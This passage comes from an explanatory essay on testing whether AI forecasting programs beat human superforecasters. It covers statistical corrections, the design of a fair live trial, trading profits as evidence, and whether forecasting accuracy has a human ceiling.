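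The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It is designed to keep lucky results to about 5%, on average, of those declared statistically significant. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its place in the order. Schoenegger and colleagues had p-values of 0.002, 0.026 and 0.850 for their three main tests. The first becomes 0.002 × 3/1 = 0.006, the second becomes 0.026 × 3/2 = 0.039, and the third doesn't change. The first two are still below 0.05, so those findings remain statistically significant.

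Cassi's program had a p-value of 0.004 for beating the market price on ForecastBench, the lowest among the 527 entries. Multiplying it by 527 to correct for the number of entries gives more than 1, so the result is nowhere near significant. This correction may be too strict, because 437 of the entries were clearly worse than the market and had no real chance of beating it by luck. But even among the other 90, if none was truly better than the market, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would do as well as Cassi's did.

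A tester can avoid these corrections by choosing a single comparison in advance, as Metaculus does when it tests one team of bots against the Pros.

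## What a credible demonstration would require

A developer who believes a program forecasts better than the best human teams could test this in one live trial of about 1,500 questions spread over a year. The same trial could test two weaker claims: that the program beats individual forecasters, and that it matches a team at a lower cost. The numbers below are one workable choice, and an organiser with less money could reduce some of them.

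### The organiser and the questions

The organiser shouldn't sell forecasts or build forecasting programs. It could be a university or a public agency such as IARPA, which has run a forecasting tournament before. The Forecasting Research Institute is another obvious candidate, but its president is Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*), so it would be better if outsiders settled any disputed questions.

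Governments, companies and charities would nominate topics, and writers would turn these into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions that no prediction market covers. The organiser would draw 1,000 of them by public lottery and another 500, also by lottery, from heavily traded markets. No more than two questions could be about the same event, no subject could make up more than a fifth of the total, and deadlines would range from two weeks to six months.

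Numerical questions are better left to a side contest, because Metaculus found that some bot makers raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people drawing a curve on a screen couldn't easily do.

Before the first question, the organiser would publish:

- the one program that each developer is entering, and the members of each human team
- any statistical adjustment to either side's probabilities
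- the main comparison, the score and the threshold for calling the program superior
- the treatment of missing forecasts and of questions that turn out to be unanswerable

The test would need a rule for unanswerable questions, since Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament. Developers could switch to newer models during the year, since their customers would get those too, but they would have to log every change.

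Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows that a third party can already do some of this. The group, which monitors American democracy, publishes forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and Metaculus users. The forecasts have different dates, and the experts covered only six of the main events, so they can't be used to tell which forecaster is best. But a public record makes it harder for a company to leave out its bad forecasts when it reports its results.

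### The human teams

The organiser would recruit 60 people with excellent forecasting records and divide them into six teams of ten. Recruiting that many seems feasible, since 39 superforecasters took part in ForecastBench's 2024 round. Each question would go to one team, which would have three days to make its first forecast and could update it until the deadline.

Each team member would record a private probability before seeing anyone else's, and then the team would discuss the question and agree on a forecast. The private probabilities would show how well individuals forecast, without a separate test.

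If each member spends two hours on a question and earns $75 an hour, a team forecast costs $1,500. The trial needs 2,000 team forecasts, including 500 from a second team that answers some of the same questions with AI help. The total is $3 million before updates and bonuses, far more than the Metaculus Cup's $5,000 in prizes. Bonuses should rise steadily with accuracy, since a single prize for the winner would encourage gambling.

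The program would receive each question an hour before the team's first deadline. Both sides would then have the same news, and the developer's staff would have little time to correct the program's answer. The program and the team could both search the live web but couldn't see each other's forecasts.

Teams working without AI would not be allowed to use language models. This rule would be hard to enforce, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. The organiser could supply a browser that removes the summaries, but would still have to trust people not to open a chatbot on their phones.

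### With and without prices, and with AI help

| Who forecasts | Questions | Market price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | All 1,500 | Hidden |
| Program, in a separate run | The 500 market questions | Shown |
| Human teams | All 1,500 | Hidden, then shown for a second forecast on the 500 market questions |
| Human teams using the program | 500 drawn from all 1,500 | Hidden |

The main comparison is between the program and the human teams when neither sees a market price. If the program matches the teams only when both see the price, its accuracy depends on access to that price. The organiser would also compare the program's forecasts with the price to find out whether they add anything to it.

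The teams have to forecast before they see the market price, because people can't forget a price once they have seen it. The program can answer the same question in separate runs, with and without the price. Hiding prices will never work perfectly, because news articles quote them. The 1,000 questions without a market provide a check on this, since they have no price to leak.

The comparison in the last row of the table would help show how much human supervision AI forecasters still need, which de Neufville sees as the open question. If teams using the program do better than the program alone, the supervision improves accuracy, and if they do worse, people are overruling good forecasts. The teams would take turns using the program so that one unusually strong team couldn't decide the result.

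### The score and the threshold

The main score would be the Brier score, averaged for each question over dates fixed in advance. The organiser would also score the first forecasts separately. A program can easily check the news every hour, so if it leads only after updates, its advantage probably comes more from frequent checking than from better judgement, though that would still be useful to a customer.

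The program would count as superior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two sides was in its favour. The two would count as equal if the whole interval was within 0.01 of zero. If both conditions were met, the program would have a real but small lead. The 0.01 margin is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

Without a margin like this, people may argue about differences that don't matter. Harford gives Brier Index scores on ForecastBench of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI programs, a difference of about 0.0006 in Brier score. Confirming that difference would take about 200,000 questions if the standard deviation of the gap from question to question is 0.1.

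Showing that two forecasters are equal takes somewhat more questions than detecting a difference of the same size. For an 80% chance of success when they really are equal, the organiser needs about

n ≈ 10.5 × s² / 0.01²

independent questions, or 1,050 if s is 0.1. Starting with 1,500 leaves about 1,360 if the organiser annuls as many as Metaculus did. If all of those come in pairs about the same event, with a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 1,050 independent questions.

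The comparisons that use only 500 questions are less precise and could reliably detect a gap of about 0.01 only if s is closer to 0.065. That is plausible when both sides work from the same program or the same price.

### Three different claims

To show that a program is as accurate as the teams but cheaper, a developer only has to show that it is less than 0.01 worse than they are, which takes about 780 independent questions. The cost advantage is already large. Astral Codex Ten paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040. The program read 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7% after five minutes. Preseen's program estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Nobody will know for years whether any of these estimates was right, but a donor would probably make the same decision with any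 of them.

A fair comparison of costs has to include the time people spend wording the question and checking the answer. Two equally accurate forecasts aren't necessarily equally useful. Harford argues that experts and decision makers learn from working through possible futures together, much as a student learns from drafting an essay, and that they lose this benefit if they just buy a forecast.

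The claim that a program is more accurate than individual forecasters could mean that it beats most good forecasters or that it beats the best one. The private forecasts can test both. To test whether the program beats the best, the organiser should identify the best people from the first half of the year and compare them with the program in the second half, because picking the highest scorer from the same questions would partly select for luck.

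To show that a program is more accurate than the best human teams, a developer would have to show that it beats the six teams as a group, because each team would answer only about 250 questions without AI, too few to identify the best one. Many leading forecasters now use AI in their normal work, so a developer who claims to beat any forecaster a client could hire would also have to beat the teams when they use the program.

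### How existing tests compare

| Requirement | FiveThirtyNine | AIA Forecaster backtest | ForecastBench, July 2026 | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Metaculus bots against Pros, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser doesn't build or sell forecasts | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Forecasts came before outcomes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People and programs had the same questions | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
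| Main comparison fixed before outcomes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Strong human team that could confer | No | Strong people, no team | Strong people, no team | No | Yes |
| Results with and without market prices | No | On 76 questions | Only for the institute's own models | No | No |
| Separate human-plus-AI results | No | No | No | No | No |
| Could reliably detect a gap of 0.01 | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |

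The Metaculus contest between bots and Pros comes closest to a credible demonstration, and its main weakness is that the two groups share too few questions. If the Pros had answered all 297 of the bots' questions in spring 2026 instead of a third of them, and Metaculus had done the same for three seasons, there would have been about 890 shared questions and a margin of error of about 1.2 points instead of 3.6. Metaculus could do this without designing a new contest, though it would have to pay for three times as much of the Pros' work.

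### Trading profits as evidence

A forecaster who knows when market prices are wrong can make money, so a long record of profits might seem to make a trial unnecessary. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that Preseen's founder had described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed not to depend on whether shares rise overall, and that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blog's author believed both companies, but the figures came from conversations with founders, not from audited accounts.

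Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi profit if the story is accurate. If every bet is fairly priced, a trader's expected wealth doesn't grow, so the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. Even if a thousand people had tried this with different bots, the chance of any of them succeeding by luck would be below 2%.

The stock-market result is much easier to get by luck. If a portfolio's yearly return relative to the market typically varies by 20 percentage points, a portfolio chosen without skill will beat the market by at least 25 points in about one year in ten. Many companies trade with AI, and those that lose money have little reason to publicize their results.

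Traders can also make money without forecasting better than other people:

- **Speed.** On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. The market's probability of a release that year then jumped to 95–99%, as Alur and colleagues describe. A program that read the announcement first could have bought at the old price, although everyone else would have made the same forecast minutes later.
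- **Hidden risk.** Suppose a trader pays 97 cents for contracts that pay a dollar 96% of the time. These bets lose money on average, but the trader still has a 29% chance of winning 30 independent ones in a row and looking very skilled.
- **Market-making.** A trader who buys at 48 cents and sells at 52 earns four cents on each pair of trades, whatever happens. The danger is that better-informed people will take the other side.

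Even profits from honest disagreement with the market don't show that a program forecasts better than the market overall. Suppose the program's probability is p, the price is c, and the program buys p − c contracts, or sells if the number is negative. If o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the profit is (p − c)(o − c). Averaged over many questions and before fees, this equals

average profit = ½ × [(market's Brier score − program's Brier score) + average of (p − c)²]

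The last term is positive whenever the program and the market disagree, so a program can have a worse Brier score than the market and still make money. The AIA Forecaster seems to have been in this position on Alur and colleagues' 322 prediction markets. Its score was 0.015 worse than the market's, but buying or selling one contract for each percentage point of disagreement would have earned roughly $1.50 per forecast before fees. This calculation uses a backtest, so leaked information may have contributed to the profit.

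An auditor would need to see every account, deposit, fee and abandoned strategy from a start date announced in advance, with the time of each trade. This could rule out survivorship bias, where only the winners report their results, and show how much of the profit came from speed or market-making. A cleaner test would fix the list of markets and the size of the bets, and require the program to wait an hour after each forecast before trading and to hold every contract until the question resolves.

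Even audited profits couldn't show that AI forecasts better than the best people, who probably beat these markets too. A program could also forecast well and make no profit. Preseen's founder didn't expect to repeat the Kalshi result, because the program had already taken most of the easiest profits and rivals with similar programs were competing for the rest.

### Proposals for new contests

Metaculus made the simplest proposal in 2024, when it invited FiveThirtyNine into its contest. One season would probably have been enough to test the claim. If the program had trailed the human forecasters by as much as it trailed the crowd in Halawi's rerun, the gap would normally have been detectable with about 27 independent questions.

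In July 2026 Good Judgment asked whether anyone wanted to run a contest it would prefer to ForecastBench, open to both people and language models, with a public dashboard tracking the most accurate. This would fix several weaknesses of ForecastBench. However, if the dashboard showed current forecasts, people and models could copy each other's best forecasters, so the organiser would have to keep forecasts secret until each question closed. The proposal also doesn't include separate results with and without market prices.

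The new superforecaster round that the Forecasting Research Institute planned for autumn 2026 is a smaller change. The institute didn't say in its July announcement whether the superforecasters will work in teams, update their forecasts or see market prices. Those choices will largely determine whether the round can support a claim about the best human teams.

### Would the answer come too late?

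The full trial would take about 18 months, because the last questions need up to six months to resolve. Its results might seem out of date by then. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting programs. If that gap held, a chatbot available when the trial ended could forecast better than the specialised program tested at the start.

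This is a good reason to publish results along the way, but the organiser has to plan for the repeated checks. If the organiser checks for a winner five times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, there is about a 14% chance of declaring one when the two sides are equal. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check lowers that chance to 5%.

Some results would also go out of date sooner than others. A finding that people were still ahead might not hold for the next model. If a program beat the human teams, its successors probably would too, though the developer should check that an update hadn't made it worse.

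Many users don't need to wait for a trial. Someone who is curious about a charity's chances can reasonably pay $8 for a forecast now. A government that plans to replace its analysts with a program has much more to lose, so an 18-month delay is easier to justify.

Astral Codex Ten expects two more years of progress to show whether AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people. If AI does, a small trial of about 90 independent questions will be enough to reliably detect a lead of 0.03. The full 1,500 questions are necessary only if AI and the best people stay close.

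## What the results say about a human ceiling in forecasting

By summer 2026 the best AI programs were forecasting about as well as the best human teams. They may have been passing the human level as they improved, or they may have come close to a limit set by chance, just as nobody can predict the flip of a fair coin. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that skilled human forecasters are already near such a limit, in which case no program will ever beat them by much.

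### The prediction and the first replies

Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They think machines easily beat people at chess because it depends so much on fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks do. In many other tasks, they say, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people already do nearly as well as possible.

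Their two examples are persuading people to act against their own interests and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at this kind of forecasting, and they were most confident of this when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The prediction is hard to score because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would be "meaningful". They also weren't sure how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. Suppose a program gets a better Brier score than a team only because the team is too cautious. Platt scaling could correct the team's probabilities, and it is arguably one of the simple tools that the prediction allows.

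*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, says that events are already proving Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction false. Its evidence is that language models had overtaken the general public and were about a year of progress behind superforecasters. But the prediction was about trained forecasters. It is consistent with models trailing them, and also with the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute announced two months later.

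The essay makes a better point about Narayanan and Kapoor's wider claim that AI is not more intelligent than people who use AI. On that view, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on the human side. In forecasting, a team that could consult its AI opponent could always at least tie by copying the AI's answers. The prediction can fail only if "simple automated tools" excludes the best AI forecasters.

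The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, co-written by Scott Alexander. The reply accepts that some error is unavoidable but argues that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argues that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have picked professional pundits, in 2010 individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without special tools, and that each guess would have been too low. It adds that evolution did not select people for the best possible Brier scores.

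The history is a good reason to doubt claims that today's best forecasters can't be beaten. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, because each past improvement may have used up some of it. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much left, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

### The part of the score that nobody can remove

A forecaster who says p when the true probability is q has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Averaging over many questions gives

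expected Brier score = average of q(1 − q) + average of (p − q)²

The average of q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, which depends only on the questions. The average of (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, which would be zero for a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor claim, in effect, that this second error is already small for the best human forecasters.

The table shows a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question.

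| True chance | Forecast | Irreducible error | Forecaster's own error | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | | **0.1775** | **0.01** | **0.1875** |

About 95% of this forecaster's score comes from chance. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.1775.

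Nobody can fill in this table for real questions, because each event happens only once and the data record its outcome, not its true chance. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of ten elections, and seven of the favourites win. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but these results are consistent with different levels of irreducible error. It is 0.21 if every favourite really had a 70% chance, and zero if seven were certain to win, three were certain to lose, and better polls could have shown which.

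We therefore have to infer the limit from how well people and programs do. Since a forecaster's own error can't be negative, the irreducible error can't be higher than the best long-run score anyone achieves. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions in ForecastBench, so unless they were lucky, the irreducible error on those questions was at most about 0.083. We can't tell from their score alone whether it was, say, 0.08, which would leave almost no room for improvement, or 0.02, which would leave a lot.

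The true chance of an event also depends on what the forecaster could have known, so a limit on forecasting only makes sense relative to some body of information. The AI Futures Project points out that a god with complete foreknowledge would give every event a probability of 0% or 100%.

Suppose the national news justifies a 60% chance that a minister will resign this month. A local newspaper has reported whether the minister's party branch still supports them. The chance of resignation is 30% if the branch does and 90% if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The irreducible error is 0.24 for people who read only the national news. For readers of the local paper, it is 0.21 if the branch still supports the minister and 0.09 if it doesn't, an average of 0.15. The fall from 0.24 to 0.15 equals the variance of the better-informed probability, which is always 30 points above or below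 60%.

Speed is hard to separate from accuracy in forecasting, although Narayanan and Kapoor say that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks. A program that can read a thousand local newspapers before the deadline can reach a lower error than a team that can read twenty, even if both reason equally well.

### What different results would show

FiveThirtyNine, a simple program built on GPT-4o, was less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. This is not evidence for a human ceiling, because it doesn't show how large the crowd's own error was. Less than two years later, programs with a broadly similar design matched superforecasters.

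Parity between AI and human forecasters doesn't settle whether there is a human ceiling either. Equal scores on the same questions mean that their errors are equally large, but both could be close to zero or substantial. The Forecasting Research Institute treats the superforecasters' score as a reference point, not a maximum, and says that AI may yet exceed it.

Metaculus' contests don't show whether the bots had stopped improving by summer 2026 or were improving as fast as ever. The bots gained only about a point on the Pros between spring and summer 2026, after gaining about 19 points over the previous year. Another four months at the earlier pace would have put them about 5 points ahead of the Pros, and the summer result is too imprecise to rule out a lead that large.

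A clear AI lead would be much more informative. If a program and a human team have the same information and the program's expected Brier score is lower by d, the team's expected score must be at least d worse than the best possible score, because the program can't do better than that. A lead of 0.01 would mean that the team's forecasts were typically at least ten percentage points away from the best possible ones. The distance could be greater, since the program's forecasts would probably be imperfect too.

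If a market price is already the best probability anyone could give, mixing in another forecast can't improve it in the long run. Combining the AIA Forecaster with market prices improved on the market's Brier score by 0.005. If leaked answers didn't contribute to that improvement, the market's own error was at least that large, so prices were typically at least seven percentage points off. This shows that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices, but not that they can be more accurate than the best human forecasters, who can also beat the market.

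*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, found instead that leading models added almost nothing to a liquid market price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added an order of magnitude more than the models in the one round for which their forecasts are public. The AIA Forecaster may have done better than these models because it searches the web, while the institute's own models on ForecastBench get no news.

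If the preprint is right, people found useful information that the models missed, so the models' lack of progress was not due to a limit on what anyone could predict. However, the human result comes from a single round, and the preprint appeared in June 2026, a month before the institute announced that programs had caught up.

### Levelling off by copying people

Even a long plateau at the human level wouldn't prove that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The computational physicist who tried FiveThirtyNine in 2024 suggested another explanation. Language models are trained on many human forecasts, and the articles they find often quote betting odds or experts. A program might turn an expert's "almost definitely won't happen" into 5% and average it with other opinions. If it does little else, it is estimating what people think, and its accuracy may level off near the crowd's.

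The physicist guessed that FiveThirtyNine mostly worked this way. For example, it gave a 15% chance that nuclear power would be the largest source of US electricity in 2028. It had weighed articles for and against nuclear power but hadn't worked out how many reactors could open by then, given that a reactor takes about seven years to build. When the physicist told ChatGPT to estimate current output, new construction and retirements first, it gave 2%.

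Later systems have also shown signs of copying, as GPT-4.5 did with the market prices on ForecastBench. But copying can't fully explain AI forecasting, because the models that predicted games of Freeciv had no human opinions about those games to copy, and at the shortest horizon they still did better than answering 50% every time.

A program that only collects opinions could still be more accurate than the crowd, by giving more weight to people with good records or by adjusting the forecast when the crowd is too cautious. It would miss anything that nobody had written about.

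Questions with little published opinion would help separate the two explanations. A program that depends on copying should do much worse than skilled people on an obscure local election that no market covers. If the best people are near a real limit and the program forecasts independently, it should do about as well as they do even on those questions.

### The 2010 study of sports and films

The best-known evidence that there is little room for improvement comes from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction-market forecasts with very simple statistical models for more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

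The simplest football model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A slightly better one added half the difference between the home team's recent winning percentage and the visitors'. If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, its chance was 58% + 12.5%, or about 70%. The better film model used only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it.

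| Forecast | No details | Simple model | Market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football, final points difference (typical error) | 14.5 points | 13.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Football, home win (Brier score) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Baseball, home win (Brier score) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Film, opening revenue (typical error on a log scale) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The study reports root mean squared error, which for yes-or-no questions is the square root of the Brier score, so the table shows its figures squared. On the study's measure, the market beat the simple model by 3% for football scores and 6% for films. A free contest for football fans, with cash prizes for accuracy, came within 1% of the market. Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

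We would expect these results if markets were close to the limit, but also if the market and the simple model both lacked important information, such as which players were hiding injuries. The study directly shows that a great deal of money and expertise added little to the accuracy of forecasts based on two or three obvious facts.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied it to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in AGI Friday in July 2026. He expects programs to become slightly better than the best people in the next couple of years, but not much better, though he allows that a true superintelligence might be different. Reeves thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A reply on Astral Codex Ten objects that six-day weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1990.

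Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but not about what it means for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is an exception and people are close to the limit at many other tasks. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception and expects AI to become far better than people at most things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. No AI will ever be better than a person at it, but we can't infer from that how powerful AI will become.

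Alexander called forecasting a "great test case" on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if programs level off at the top human level, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about a ceiling in persuasion and research, and that if programs keep improving, we should expect the same in other skills. But even a real ceiling in forecasting would be weak evidence about research. An election forecast has irreducible error because the election itself is uncertain, and a mathematical proof has no equivalent source of error.

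### Alexander's estimate of the room above humans

Alexander answered Reeves in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He gave about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people, and about a 30% chance that it will stop at or slightly above their level.

He first questioned whether the market's advantage in the 2010 study was small. Knowing how good the two football teams were reduced the typical error by 0.8 points, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4. So the market added half as much as knowing how good the teams were, which sounds much more impressive than 3%.

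Alexander also argued that sport is a bad guide to other subjects because leagues try to make games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. Goel and colleagues had already considered this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In those games, the simple model's typical error was 13.5 points, only slightly larger than the two markets' errors of 13.0 and 13.2. They had also included films because no one designs a film's revenue to be hard to predict.

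On Metaculus, the Pros' Brier scores are about 0.13 better than always answering 50%, compared with 0.04 for the football market. Astral Codex Ten takes this as proof that the numbers from sport don't apply to geopolitics. That is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone could do better than the Pros, because the 0.13 measures how much error they have already removed, not how much they could still remove. Metaculus also has more questions with near-certain answers than football does, and these let any competent forecaster score far better than always answering 50%.

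Alexander then tried to estimate the highest score a program could reach. He used a Metaculus scale on which GPT-4 scores zero and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. By his rough figures, answering 50% to every question scores −20, the Metaculus crowd scores 25, the best AI forecasters 30 and professional superforecasters 35. Samotsvety, a small group with an outstanding record that he considers the best human team, might reach 40 to 50 under ideal conditions.

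| If AI improves on the best people by as much as… | AI's highest score | Average probability for an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on the best players | 85 | 62% |

For chess, he used the handicap that a top program can give a leading human player and still play on even terms. This has grown from less than one pawn in 1997 to about 2.4 pawns now, which he rounded up to three. He estimated that three pawns were worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and treated that gap as equivalent to the one between Samotsvety and the Metaculus Pros.

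The result depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. If the team scores 40, it is 5 points above the Pros, and adding three times that gap to its score puts the limit at 55. If it scores 50, the same method gives 95. Chess is also a strange guide to irreducible error because it has none. Perfect play from any position leads to a definite result.

The other two rows assume that AI will bring another improvement as large as an earlier one, which is what Reeves doubts. They show how large such an improvement would be, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. Alexander acknowledges that much of the conversion was rough and relied increasingly on AI. None of these calculations produces his 70%, which is an overall judgement.

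Alexander and Reeves may also disagree less than the 70% suggests. A program that scored 56 would be only 6 points ahead of Samotsvety at its best, which Reeves could call slightly superhuman and Alexander could call a normal-sized technological advance. Alexander found one more piece of evidence for Reeves's side. He asked an AI coding tool to repeat the football analysis with recent bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, and it reported almost the same results as in 2010, despite far more trading. He couldn't follow the tool's reasoning and doesn't vouch for the results.

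### What a small gain would be worth

The 54% is an average over good calls and bad ones, so moving up from 50% is a bigger improvement than it sounds. A calibrated program would reach 54% by giving a probability of 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half, since 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 is about 0.54. Its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. To average 62%, it would have to give probabilities of about 75% or 25%, and its Brier score would be 0.19.

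The value of such a gain depends on the decision. Suppose a strike would cost a port $10 million, and the port can pay in advance for protection against it. The true chance of a strike is 30%, so protection is worth buying if it costs less than $3 million. A forecast of 40% would lead the port to pay up to $4 million. If protection costs $3.5 million, the port buys it and wastes $500,000 on average. If protection costs $2 million or $5 million, the port makes the right choice anyway.

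If the price of protection is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million, the forecast leads to the wrong choice one time in ten, and each wrong choice costs $500,000 on average. The expected loss is therefore $50,000. Under this assumption, the general rule is

value of a better forecast = ½ × amount at stake × improvement in expected Brier score

An improvement of 0.02 would be worth $100,000 to the port, although in most cases it would change nothing.

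Goel and colleagues argued that small gains in forecasting matter in betting and high-frequency trading, where many tiny advantages add up, but rarely in policy or business, where important decisions are infrequent and a forecast is only one of many possible sources of error. This describes a single manager's experience well, but an insurer or a government that makes thousands of such decisions would come much closer to getting the average benefit.

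Cheap forecasts would be valuable even if AI never became more accurate than the best people. Astral Codex Ten points out that hiring human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions do it. Suppose a family business has $10,000 at stake and no idea whether an event will happen. By the rule above, a forecast that improves its expected score from 0.25 to 0.20 is worth $250, which justifies paying $8 for a program but not $1,500 for a human team.

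Speed would also improve the forecasts people can get. Skilled traders often neglect small markets because they may need several hours to find a mispriced one and several more to work out a better probability. Programs can check hundreds of markets a week. Alexander expects this to make it practical for ordinary users to propose their own questions and get well-informed prices. Those prices would be useful even if a top human team could do better, because no such team would have looked at the question.

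Widely trusted forecasts could also change the events they describe. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast that colds will become much rarer. People who believe it may decide not to buy nasal sprays or improve the ventilation in their buildings, and then colds may stay common. The commenter expects this effect to make some events easier to predict and others harder, so the limit on forecasting could move as more people use AI forecasts.
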